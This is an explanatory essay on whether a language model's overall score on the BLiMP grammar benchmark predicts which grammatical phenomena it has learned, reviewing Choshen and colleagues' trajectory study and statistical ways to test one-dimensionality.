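# Is language model learning one-dimensional? How far overall performance predicts which grammar a model has acquired

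## The claim and the measurements behind it

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening words of a sentence, it gives a probability for each possible continuation. Developers train it on large amounts of text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the continuations that occur in the text get higher probabilities. Although nobody gives the model rules of grammar, a trained model tends to assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, and researchers can track how this tendency develops during training.

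In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021; conference version 2022) proposed that a language model's grammatical development is approximately one-dimensional. They argued that a model's overall performance is enough to tell which grammatical generalisations it has learned so far, meaning regularities such as the agreement of a verb with its subject. This claim combines several others, and one could be true without the others. Separating them requires knowing something about what the researchers measured.

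### Prediction, checkpoints and loss

A separate program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Training repeats one step many times: the training program compares the model's predictions with a batch of real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters.

To study training, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as it learns. Pythia-1.4B, an openly available model, has 154 checkpoints from a single run. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) lists them as the untrained network, ten checkpoints at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every thousand steps up to step 143,000. Anyone can run the same test on every checkpoint and plot the results.

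Training pushes down a quantity known as the loss, which is the average penalty for the tokens that really occurred:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before it)

T is the number of tokens in the text. The loss on a single token is 0 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave it 1/2, and 4.6 if it gave it 1/100. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it carries the same information on another scale. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about seven tokens.

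Loss allows a fair comparison only between models with the same tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) uses untrained models to show why. An untrained model spreads its probability about evenly over its V possible tokens, so its loss is about log V, and the model with the smallest vocabulary has the lowest loss. The common remedy of bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens, does not fix this. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel, so on English web text untrained models score best with a vocabulary near 24,000. Choshen and colleagues could use perplexity to align two sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model design, but not to align GPT-2 with Transformer-XL, because that design has a different vocabulary.

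### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

A falling loss shows that a model predicts text better. It does not show which regularities of grammar the model has picked up, and for that researchers use minimal pairs, two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, give this example:

- The cats annoy Tim. (grammatical)
- The cats annoys Tim. (ungrammatical)

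Researchers score the pair by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the successive tokens of each sentence (or, equivalently, adding their logarithms) and comparing the two totals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The cats" a model gives "annoy" a probability of 0.002 and "annoys" 0.0005, and that it gives "Tim" 0.001 in either case. If all the other probabilities are the same, the grammatical sentence is four times as probable, and the model passes. The model passes whenever the grammatical sentence is more probable, even if the ratio is only 1.01.

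The total also includes the probabilities of words after the critical one, which can change the result. A model might give "is" a higher probability than "are" directly after "The cats" but still give "The cats are numerous" a higher total than "The cats is numerous", because "numerous" is much more probable after "are" than after "is". Warstadt and colleagues compared whole-sentence scoring with two methods that look only at the critical word. Overall accuracies were broadly similar, but Transformer-XL did much worse on some kinds of agreement with whole-sentence scoring.

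The test compares two sentences, rather than checking whether a single sentence is probable enough, because a sentence's probability depends on more than its grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) models it as depending both on how likely people are to express the sentence's message and on whether they express it without an error. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", which the paper explains by the fact that people seldom mention several moons. The two sentences in a well-made pair express the same message, so only the error can make their probabilities differ.

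Critics of the method, including Leivada and colleagues, reply that people can judge a sentence on its own, and that if probability reflects grammar, a threshold should separate good sentences from bad. Hu and colleagues looked for such a threshold by pooling grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and sorting them by probability and by several adjusted versions of it. Separation never rose above 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, yet the same models got about 80% of the pairs right. Their theory predicts that there will be no clear threshold, so its absence doesn't prove that the models lack grammatical knowledge. But this defence depends on how well the pairs are matched. If the two sentences differ in message as well as in grammar, the test partly measures what people tend to write about.

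BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, contains 67 paradigms, each a narrow test with 1,000 sentence pairs. Linguists wrote templates, which a program filled from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Some sentences are odd as a result ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but the oddity affects both sentences in a pair alike. Guessing scores 50%. The majority vote of paid human raters matched the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs they saw, and individual raters matched it on 88.6%.

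The paradigms fall into 12 broader phenomena. One is island effects, which are limits on where in a sentence a question word can come from. English allows "Which bikes is John fixing?" but not "Which is John fixing bikes?" Another phenomenon, argument structure, concerns the subjects and objects that a verb can take and has nine paradigms. Ellipsis, the omission of words that the listener can supply, has two. An average over paradigms therefore gives argument structure more than four times the weight of ellipsis.

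### A path through 67 dimensions

Choshen and colleagues describe each checkpoint by its performance vector, the list of its 67 accuracies:

pv = (accuracy on paradigm 1, accuracy on paradigm 2, …, accuracy on paradigm 67)

The overall score is the average of this list. Each checkpoint can also be plotted as a point in a space with 67 axes, one for each paradigm, and a training run is then a path through that space. At the start of training, a model generally assigns equal probability to the good and the bad sentence of a pair, as *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) observes of one model, so the path should begin near 50% on most axes. A perfect model would be at the point where every accuracy is 100%.

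The overall score determines very little of this by itself. All the points with an average of 70% form a flat, 66-dimensional slice through the space. One paradigm could fall from 100% to 0% and the average would drop by only about 1.5 percentage points. If the overall score does predict the rest of the vector, that must be because of how models learn, since arithmetic does not guarantee it.

Every training run is one-dimensional in a trivial sense, because its checkpoints come in order and a curve can be drawn through them. The step number is then enough to look up the entire vector. This isn't a finding, since it would also be true of a model that learned phenomena in a random order and then forgot half of them.

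To be substantive, the claim must also require that different training runs follow the same curve and that a model's overall score is enough to locate it on that curve. The second condition can fail even within a single run. If the model gets worse at one grammatical phenomenon while improving at another, its overall score can stay the same or return to an earlier value even though the mix of things it gets right has changed.

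In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared 2,296 training set-ups for networks that classify small images. Two runs can pass through the same points at different speeds, which makes them look different when compared step by step. They therefore indexed each run by its progress, meaning roughly how far it had come from guessing evenly towards the correct labels. Indexed this way, larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster. Networks of different designs took similar but distinguishable paths.

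In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) recorded the probabilities that Pythia checkpoints of five sizes give to the same set of about 10,000 texts. The paths of the five sizes overlap along the directions in which the checkpoints vary most, but separate along directions in which they vary less. Whether two runs follow the same path therefore depends on how closely we compare them, so any claim that they do needs a stated tolerance.

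### Three readings of the claim

The weakest reading, the shared-order claim, is that different models acquire the same phenomena in the same order. *Language acquisition* (2023) reports evidence for this from GPT-2 models trained from 48 random seeds (a seed fixes a network's starting parameters) and tested on 96 linguistic probes every 100 training steps. Among the probes that the models learned, the order of acquisition correlated at 0.743 between models, so it was largely shared but not identical.

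The sufficiency claim is stronger. It holds that a model's overall score determines the rest of its performance vector to within measurement error. In symbols, pv ≈ f(s), where s is the overall score and f is a single function for all models. Measurement error is small here, because an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If all models' overall scores rise through the same values, sufficiency implies a shared order, since the models pass through the same performance vectors in the same sequence, but a shared order does not imply sufficiency.

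On the single-factor claim, one underlying quantity accounts for nearly all the shared variation in scores across models. Its usual form is an equation for each paradigm:

accuracy = a + b × g + remainder

Here g is one number for each checkpoint, a and b are constants specific to the paradigm, and the remainder is what g does not explain. Researchers look for g with principal component analysis or factor analysis. The single-factor claim differs from sufficiency because "nearly all" allows remainders well above measurement error.

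Some invented accuracies (in per cent) for three models and three phenomena make the differences visible.

| Model | Checkpoint | Agreement | Binding | Islands | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | early | 75 | 55 | 50 | 60 |
| A | middle | 90 | 65 | 55 | 70 |
| A | late | 95 | 85 | 60 | 80 |
| B | early | 65 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| B | middle | 75 | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| B | late | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
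| C | early | 60 | 65 | 55 | 60 |
| C | middle | 70 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| C | late | 80 | 85 | 75 | 80 |

Models A and B share the same order, with agreement ahead of binding (which noun a word like "himself" may refer to) and binding ahead of islands at every checkpoint. Sufficiency still fails, because an overall score of 70 corresponds to 90% on agreement in A but 75% in B.

B and C do not share an order of learning, since C is better at binding than at agreement throughout. Yet the general level of the scores accounts for 94% of the variation in their six rows. Someone who looked only at that percentage would call the two models one-dimensional and get the order of learning wrong for one of them.

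Two real models can have nearly the same overall score and still differ on particular kinds of grammar. Warstadt and colleagues tested Transformer-XL and an LSTM, an older type of network, both trained on roughly 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Transformer-XL scored 69.6% overall and the LSTM 69.8%, and their accuracies across the 67 paradigms correlated at 0.9. However, Transformer-XL led on ellipsis by 77.2% to 67.6%, and the LSTM led on irregular verb forms by 89.1% to 78.2%. The correlation is good evidence that the same paradigms tend to be hard for both models, but poor evidence that either model's overall score predicts its accuracy on ellipsis.

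A one-dimensional path can also bend. If a fourth model went through exactly the same rows as model A, but more slowly, sufficiency would hold perfectly for the pair. But a straight line from A's early row to its late row would put the middle checkpoint at 85, 70 and 55. It is actually at 90, 65 and 55, because agreement improves first and binding catches up later. The equation with a, b and g describes a straight line, so under it a bend counts as extra variation to explain.

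There is reason to expect a model's path through training to curve. The image classifiers of Mao and colleagues all strayed far from the shortest path between ignorance and truth, perhaps because networks learn easy images first. Warstadt and colleagues retrained their LSTM on text samples of different sizes. It eventually did well on both irregular forms and reflexive pronoun agreement, but it needed more text for the pronouns. These were separate models rather than checkpoints of one run, but the same unevenness within a run would curve its path.

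### What one number would replace

If the sufficiency claim held widely, a developer could measure one average, look up the profile that goes with it, and know what a model can do in areas that nobody had tested. Interest in such numbers extends beyond grammar. Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should adopt perplexity as a common measure for comparing their models and informing shared safety standards. Using the figures for 13 models that OpenAI published with his essay, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The implications for any particular ability depend on how closely that ability follows the loss.

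Warstadt and colleagues built BLiMP partly because they thought perplexity gives no detailed insight into a model's grammar. A result from Schaeffer and Koyejo seems to support this. Among 85 versions of one network trained on the same documents with different tokenizers, bits per byte on BLiMP's grammatical sentences correlated with the BLiMP score at only +0.02. But the models' scores varied only about one to two and a half times as much as those from repeated runs of the same model would, and models so close in ability would be hard to rank even with a good measure.

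## The 2022 experiment that proposed a single dimension

The idea that models follow a shared path as they learn came from research on images. Three of the four people who wrote the grammar paper had already studied the order in which neural networks learn to recognise photographs. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for labelling images, on ImageNet photographs. The copies started from different random parameters and received the photographs in different random batches, so they could have learned different photographs first.

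For each image, the researchers counted how many copies got it right after a given number of passes through the training data:

agreement = (number of networks that label the image correctly) / (number of networks)

Hacohen and colleagues found that at any moment in training, most images had an agreement near 0 or near 1, meaning that either nearly none of the networks had learned the image or nearly all of them had. If the networks had learned independently and all images were equally hard, most images would have had an agreement close to the networks' accuracy, such as 0.4 when each network got 40% of the images right. Further training moved images from near 0 to near 1, and they seldom moved back.

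Averaging an image's agreement over all of training gives a score for how early the networks learn it. These scores correlated at 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50 copies and at 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another design. Between ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet, the correlation was 0.87, even though AlexNet ends up mislabelling 45% of the images and ResNet-50 only 24%. When the researchers compared ResNet-50 and AlexNet at equal accuracy, they found that ResNet-50 learned the images AlexNet could learn before it learned others. A network's accuracy was therefore a fair guide to which images it could label.

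The shared order depended on both the networks and the data. Networks that had to classify computer-generated striped patterns showed little common order, and networks that had to memorise random labels showed none. AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by combining many simple ones, learned a set of small photographs in an order that correlated at only 0.35 with the networks' order. In *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2021) later proposed as a partial explanation that networks first learn the directions along which the images vary most. This fully explains the order in simplified networks that use only linear operations.

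The question is different for grammar than for photographs, because an image classifier trains on the task researchers test, while a language model trains to predict text and never trains on BLiMP. If different models still acquire grammar in the same order, then learning to predict text must cause them to acquire it in much the same way.

### Models, corpora and correlations

Choshen and colleagues used one GPT2-small, one Transformer-XL, and four copies of GPT2-tiny, a cut-down GPT-2, that differed only in random seed. Their main corpus combined English Wikipedia with books, and they also trained GPT2-tiny on other text, including OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. To compare their models with off-the-shelf models and with people, they used the accuracies that Warstadt and colleagues published with BLiMP.

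The researchers compared two checkpoints by correlating their performance vectors. A correlation near 1 means that the two checkpoints do well and badly on the same paradigms. Checkpoints of GPT2-tiny and GPT2-small matched by perplexity correlated above 0.9 throughout training. GPT2-tiny's correlations with the off-the-shelf neural models were lower, at 0.6 to 0.8, and its correlations with human raters stayed under 0.5.

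These lower figures are hard to interpret because GPT2-tiny never averaged above 67%, whereas the off-the-shelf GPT-2 scored 81.5% and individual human raters 88.6%. The one-dimensional claim does not imply that a model at 67% will resemble one at 81.5%, so a modest correlation between them doesn't refute it. The correlation with humans could be low either because people find different things difficult or because GPT2-tiny had not learned enough.

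Changing the corpus made more difference than changing the seed, though the difference shrank as training went on. A comparison with 5-gram models, which predict each word from the four before it by counting sequences in a corpus, supports this. Choshen and colleagues used one 5-gram model of Wikipedia and books and another of Gigaword, a news corpus. GPT2-tiny resembled the Wikipedia-and-books model more closely, even when it had trained on OpenWebText, and they had no simple explanation for this. The gap between GPT2-tiny's correlations with the two 5-gram models narrowed over roughly the first 50,000 steps and then stayed constant. So the choice of corpus seems to matter most early in training, but its influence may not disappear.

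The evidence from Transformer-XL is weaker, because the researchers compared its learning curves with those of the GPT-2 models partly by eye. They judged that it followed the same general tendencies, but it did not get as far in its training and never improved on some paradigms, including agreement between a determiner and its noun ("that chair" against "that chairs"). Choshen and colleagues attributed this to the early stage it had reached, which assumes that the models share a learning path. Testing that explanation would require checking whether the GPT-2 models had also made no progress on this kind of agreement when their overall scores were equally low.

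Models might have similar accuracies on a paradigm and still fail different sentence pairs. To find out, the researchers treated each model as an annotator who marks every pair as passed or failed, and measured the agreement among annotators with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The average κ was 0.83, and only two paradigms had values as low as 0.5 to 0.6. If the models had passed the same number of pairs but independently of one another, κ would have been near 0. The researchers calculated κ separately for each paradigm, so the high average can't come from some paradigms being easy for every model. This is perhaps the paper's best evidence that the models resemble one another in detail.

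### Testing for a peak where scores match

High correlations do not by themselves make learning one-dimensional. If island effects are always hard and agreement is always easy, any two checkpoints will correlate to some extent, however far apart they are in training. The main test therefore looked at how the correlation changes as one of the models learns:

1. Choose a reference, either one checkpoint or a finished model, and keep it fixed.
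2. Correlate its performance vector with that of every checkpoint of another model.
3. Find the checkpoint with the highest correlation.
4. Check whether that checkpoint has the same overall score as the reference.

In an invented example of a successful result, the reference has accuracies of 90, 70, 50 and 50 on four paradigms, for an overall score of 65.

| Checkpoint of the other model | Accuracies | Overall score | Correlation with the reference |
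|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70, 50, 50, 50 | 55 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 90, 65, 55, 50 | 65 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 95, 85, 70, 50 | 75 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 95, 95, 95, 55 | 85 | 0.52 |

The correlation is highest at checkpoint 2, where the overall scores match. Checkpoint 4 is a better model, but its profile differs so much from the reference's that the correlation drops by almost half. If the same paradigms were just hard for both models at every stage, there would be no reason for the correlation to rise and fall like this.

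When Choshen and colleagues compared GPT2-tiny with reference neural networks, they found the highest correlation where its overall score was closest to the reference network's. From this, they argued that overall performance is enough to predict what a model has learned.

The 5-gram model did not fit the pattern, because its correlation with GPT2-tiny did not peak where the two had the same overall score. GPT2-tiny's resemblance to models of this kind was greatest early in training and then declined. This result is useful because it shows that the test can fail. It also limits the claim, because we can infer little from a score of 61% about which paradigms a system passes unless we know that the system is a neural network. In the work on images, the AdaBoost result similarly showed that the photographs alone did not determine the order.

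The off-the-shelf neural models are a less demanding test of the claim than they seem. Even the weakest, at just under 70%, scores above GPT2-tiny's best, so GPT2-tiny's training ends before its score matches any of theirs. The claim predicts that the correlation will keep rising until the last checkpoint, but we would see the same rise if the correlation went on increasing after the scores matched. To observe a peak, the researchers needed references that GPT2-tiny overtakes. Among the models that Warstadt and colleagues had published, it overtakes only the 5-gram model, which scores 61.2%. The researchers could also use other checkpoints from their own runs.

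Even a true peak in the right place would not settle the sufficiency claim. A model could follow the common path but always score 20 points lower than the others on ellipsis and 20 points higher on binding. Its correlation with another model might still be highest where their overall scores match, but that peak would be lower. The height of the peak therefore matters as much as its position for predicting accuracy on ellipsis from the overall score.

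### What changes along the path

Choshen and colleagues examined what models resemble at each point on their common path, if they do follow one. They correlated GPT2-tiny with several much simpler models, beginning with a unigram model, which uses only the frequency of each word and ignores context.

When the sentences of a pair differ in one word, a unigram model gives the higher probability to the sentence with the more common word. It therefore passes all 1,000 pairs in a paradigm if the grammatical sentence always has the more common word, and fails them all if the grammatical sentence always has the rarer one. The unigram model scored 100% on seven paradigms, 98.1% on another and 0% on eight, so a model can evidently pass some of BLiMP's paradigms without any grammar.

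At the start of training, GPT2-tiny's performance vector correlated strongly with the unigram model's, but the correlation soon fell. The first checkpoints already did well on six of the eight paradigms that the unigram model handled well. They also did well on four of the eight that the unigram model failed completely, and word frequency cannot explain that success. On three of the other four paradigms that the unigram model failed, GPT2-tiny began at 0%, far below chance, and later improved.

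The researchers also built two altered versions of GPT2-tiny. Both ignored the order of the preceding words, and one saw only the last five tokens. Early in training, ordinary GPT2-tiny resembled both versions more than the n-gram models, which count short sequences of words. Later it resembled the n-gram models more, so word order had begun to matter. It also came to resemble the five-token version less than the one with unlimited context, which suggests that it was using more distant words. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports a related progression, from shorter to longer word sequences, in networks of three designs.

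Transformer-XL repeated only part of this sequence. Its similarity to the versions that ignore word order did not drop, and the later stages were less evident. It may have stopped earlier on the same path or followed a somewhat different one.

Choshen and colleagues then sorted GPT2-tiny's 67 learning curves into ten clusters by shape. Some paradigms improved steadily, others stayed close to 50%, and a few were almost perfect from the start. In some clusters, accuracy fell nearly to zero during training. The clusters only partly matched the linguists' categories. Morphological paradigms, which concern the forms of words, rose together and reached a median accuracy of 85%. Paradigms on the border between syntax and semantics levelled off near chance. Paradigms that BLiMP classes as purely syntax or purely semantics had no typical curve.

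One of the falling paradigms shows how this can happen. It contains pairs such as "Tara thinks that she sounded like Wayne" and the same sentence with "herself" in place of "she". A model that always gives "she" a higher probability than "herself" passes every pair, so an n-gram model can get a perfect score. GPT2-tiny did well on this paradigm while it behaved like an n-gram model, and did worse once it stopped. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall for a larger GPT-2 on a different paradigm about reflexive pronouns.

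Falling curves are compatible with a one-dimensional path, provided every model's accuracy falls at the same point. But they make the overall score a less natural measure of position on that path, because it adds up gains and losses that have different causes. The clusters also suggest that a model acquires several separate features as it learns, some of which help on BLiMP and some of which hurt. One number would be enough only if different models acquired those features on the same schedule.

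### How much the correlations establish

Choshen and colleagues call the trajectory "approximately one-dimensional" but do not say how good the approximation is. They did not predict each paradigm's accuracy from the overall score and report the errors, nor did they count how many dimensions the performance vectors occupy.

A correlation of 0.9 sounds as if it leaves little to explain. In the table that Warstadt and colleagues published, the LSTM's accuracies on individual paradigms have a standard deviation of about 23 points. If another model's accuracies correlate with these at 0.9, the best straight-line prediction of the LSTM's accuracy from the other model's will have errors with a standard deviation of

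23 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 10 points

That is several times the measurement error of about 1.3 points. At a correlation of 0.7, the figure is about 16 points. Correlations of this size are therefore far too weak to establish the sufficiency claim.

A further difficulty is that a few shared extreme scores can make two models' results correlate strongly. Suppose that two models both score 100% on the seven paradigms that the unigram model gets entirely right and 0% on the eight that it gets entirely wrong. Suppose also that their accuracies on the other 52 paradigms are unrelated, with a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 15 points. The two performance vectors will still correlate at about 0.78. GPT2-tiny's early results show, however, that real models do not share all fifteen extremes.

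Researchers on image recognition met the same problem. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 13 image networks that differed in design, training method and other settings. All 13 correctly labelled 48.2% of ImageNet's test photographs and all 13 mislabelled another 14.3%, so only the remaining 37.5% could reveal any difference. On the full set the networks agreed strongly, with a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.7. When the researchers removed the photographs that every network got right or every network got wrong, agreement between different networks fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. Removing cases of complete agreement was bound to lower the figure somewhat, but Meding and colleagues point out that two networks could still have agreed on the remaining photographs.

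For grammar the effect may be milder. In Warstadt and colleagues' table, the LSTM and Transformer-XL both score above 90% or both score below 20% on eleven paradigms. Leaving these out lowers the correlation between the two models only from 0.9 to about 0.8, so most of their resemblance comes from paradigms of intermediate difficulty. But both are finished models with similar training text. The same calculation on early checkpoints, when word frequency has more influence, might give a quite different result.

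Controlling word frequency in the test would help, but is difficult. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) provides new versions of all 67 paradigms with common, less common and rare words. It changes only the nouns, verbs and adjectives, so the shortcut remains in a pair that depends on "she" and "herself".

Choshen and colleagues acknowledge that other architectures may learn in a different order, and they leave to future work both those architectures and any phases of learning that appear only later in training. GPT2-tiny's best score on BLiMP was 67%. In *CxMP* (2026), OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters reach roughly 80% after about 50 billion tokens of training and gain only one or two points after that. GPT2-tiny's checkpoints therefore can't show the order in which a model learns whatever raises its score from 67% to 80%.

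## How to test whether learning is one-dimensional

A small example shows what a high correlation between two performance vectors can hide. Take two invented models with these accuracies (in per cent):

| Model | Agreement | Binding | Ellipsis | Islands | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 95 | 90 | 65 | 50 | 75 |
| E | 95 | 90 | 50 | 65 | 75 |

D's accuracies differ from its average by +20, +15, −10 and −25, and E's by +20, +15, −25 and −10. The correlation is therefore

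r = (20×20 + 15×15 + 10×25 + 25×10) / (20² + 15² + 10² + 25²) = 1125/1350 ≈ 0.83

The two easy phenomena keep it high, but the models rank the two hard ones in opposite orders. Someone who knew only that a model had scored 75 overall could misjudge its ellipsis score by 15 points. Choshen and colleagues give a similar example, in which one imaginary model produces only feminine nouns and another only plural ones.

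### The noise floor

Whether a 15-point gap matters depends on how much accuracies vary by chance. The 1,000 sentence pairs in a BLiMP paradigm are a sample of the pairs that its template could produce, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different accuracy. If the pairs are independent, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy as a fraction and n is the number of pairs. With 1,000 pairs the standard error is largest at an accuracy of 50%, where it is about 1.6 percentage points. At 95% it is 0.7 points. The overall score is much more precise, because averaging 67 paradigms brings the error down to 0.2 points or less. A 15-point gap is therefore far beyond noise, while a 2-point gap on one paradigm means little. Even if a prediction were perfect, about three of the 67 accuracies would miss it by more than two standard errors.

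The true floor is probably somewhat higher, because pairs built from one template resemble each other, and 1,000 of them may carry less information than 1,000 independent pairs. Random seeds add a different kind of variation. If two copies of a model trained from different seeds have the same overall score but differ by 5 points on a paradigm, the sufficiency claim is wrong by that much, even if only the seed caused the difference. Researchers should measure the spread between seeds and report it separately from the sampling error.

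Averaging paradigms into phenomena reduces noise, but it can also hide real differences. One model could get 90% and 50% on BLiMP's two ellipsis paradigms and another 50% and 90%, and both would score 70% on ellipsis. Averaging hides more in larger groups. If a model departs from the common path by about 9 points on each of the nine argument-structure paradigms, in unrelated directions, its argument-structure average will depart by only about 3 points. A test of the sufficiency claim should therefore use the accuracy on each of the 67 paradigms.

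### Comparing orders of acquisition

The shared-order claim needs only the dates at which models acquire each paradigm. A researcher chooses a criterion for acquisition, finds the first checkpoint that meets it, and ranks the paradigms by date. Spearman's rank correlation then compares the rankings of two models. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a paradigm's two ranks and n is the number of paradigms. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. Speed has no effect, so a model that learns everything ten times more slowly than another can still match it perfectly. A high value supports the shared-order claim but not the sufficiency claim.

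The result depends heavily on the criterion for counting a task as acquired. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks, such as copying text and forming plurals, in models from four families. The average rank correlation between models was 0.86 when the criterion was 50% accuracy, and 0.79 when it was 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row. It fell to 0.53 when the criterion was half of each model's own best accuracy on the task, and to 0.50 when it was four fifths of that best.

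Some invented accuracies for a single model show how the two kinds of threshold can disagree:

| Phenomenon | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 50 | 55 | 80 | 95 |
| Islands | 50 | 60 | 65 | 66 |

With a fixed threshold of 75%, the model acquires binding at checkpoint 3 and never acquires islands. Suppose the threshold is instead halfway between guessing and the model's best result. Islands then need 58%, which the model reaches at checkpoint 2, and binding needs 72.5%, which it reaches at checkpoint 3. The order has reversed. (On BLiMP a relative threshold must start from the 50% that guessing scores, since a model that guesses is already at half of any maximum.)

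Liu and colleagues favour fixed thresholds, because a weak model can reach a fraction of its own low maximum without being able to do the task. That is a good reason, but the time at which a model crosses a fixed threshold also depends on how easy the test is. If a model can pass a BLiMP paradigm from word frequency alone, it will cross 75% very early, whatever it has learned about grammar. It seems safest to report both fixed thresholds and thresholds relative to each model's maximum.

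Liu and colleagues put all the phenomena that a model never acquires in a tie for last place, which can raise the correlation between two models' learning orders. Suppose that two models fail to acquire the same 30 phenomena out of 100 and learn the other 70 in completely unrelated orders. Their rank correlation will still be about 0.65. Failing on the same 30 is a real similarity, but it is no evidence that the models share an order among the rest. A second correlation, using only the phenomena that both models acquired, would show whether they do.

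Guttman scaling, which linguists call implicational scaling, is a stricter test. It uses a table of passes and fails, with a row for each checkpoint and a column for each paradigm. On a perfect scale, any model that passes a hard paradigm also passes every easier one. Four paradigms allow 16 patterns, but a perfect scale permits only five: no passes, the easiest paradigm, the easiest two, the easiest three, or all four. The number of passes then determines which paradigms a model has passed, so a perfect scale is a pass-or-fail version of the sufficiency claim.

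The usual measure of fit is the coefficient of reproducibility:

reproducibility = 1 − (entries that break the scale) / (all entries)

By convention, results form a scale if their reproducibility is 0.9 or more. Suppose a pass requires 60% accuracy, and model D passes everything except islands while model E passes everything except ellipsis. A scale that ranks islands as hardest gets two of E's results wrong, so reproducibility for the two models is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Adding 20 easy paradigms that both models pass raises reproducibility to 1 − 2/48 ≈ 0.96, although the models are just as different as before. A fair test therefore compares reproducibility with the value that the pass rates alone would produce. Even then, the scale treats accuracies of 61% and 99% as the same, because both are passes.

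### One curve for two phenomena

State-trace analysis avoids thresholds. Psychologists use it to test whether two measures could depend on a single underlying quantity. For language models, a researcher would plot accuracy on one phenomenon against accuracy on another, with one point per checkpoint of each model. If one quantity drives both accuracies, and neither accuracy ever falls as that quantity grows, all the points must lie on a single curve, which can have any shape as long as it never turns down. If one model scores 100% on the first phenomenon and 50% on the second, and another model scores 50% on the first and 100% on the second, no such curve passes through both points.

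*In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* (Langsford, Stephens and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to people. Participants rated some sentences for overall acceptability and others for grammatical structure alone. They were more lenient about certain agreement errors when rating acceptability, and about clauses nested inside clauses when rating structure. Despite these opposite differences, the ratings were still compatible with one rising curve.

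Different results on two tasks therefore don't establish two dimensions. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* points out that a factor can affect one task and leave another unchanged even if both depend on the same quantity. When a language model improves on agreement but stays at 50% on islands, it may just be following a curved path that all models share.

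A pass, however, is only weak evidence that learning is one-dimensional. In simulations by Langsford and colleagues, the test tended to detect two underlying factors when they correlated below 0.9, but often missed them above that. Two separate abilities that both grow during training could easily correlate above 0.9. The test is also uninformative for a single training run, because every accuracy depends on the training step. As *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings* explains for face recognition, several quantities that depend on one another can produce a single curve. A useful test compares runs that could have followed different curves.

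A failed test can also be ambiguous. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* notes that if the curve turns down, either there is more than one underlying quantity or it is wrong to assume that the measures never fall as the quantity grows. That assumption is doubtful for BLiMP, because GPT2-tiny's accuracy on some paradigms fell as training continued.

### Principal components and what inflates them

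Principal component analysis takes in the whole table of accuracies. It finds the weighted sum of paradigms that varies most across the checkpoints, then another that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A first component with a very large share of the variance supports the single-factor claim at most, and sometimes it does not support even that. Suppose two runs each have nine checkpoints and two phenomena:

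| Checkpoints | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 |
| 6 to 9 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |

The average of all 18 points is (75, 75), and every point is equally far from it. Sixteen lie on the diagonal along which both accuracies rise together, and the other two, the middle checkpoints, lie on the perpendicular diagonal. The first component therefore explains 16/18, or 89%, of the variance, even though the two runs learned the phenomena in opposite orders.

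The percentage also depends on when the researchers saved their checkpoints, even if the learning itself is the same. The first component would explain 67% of the variance with only one checkpoint before the middle and one after it, but 99% with 50 before and 50 after.

Checkpoint spacing matters in real data too. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained small networks to fit straight-line relationships from examples in their input, then ran a single principal component analysis on the outputs of all the networks at all checkpoints. Evenly spaced checkpoints gave noticeably different components from checkpoints that were densest early in training.

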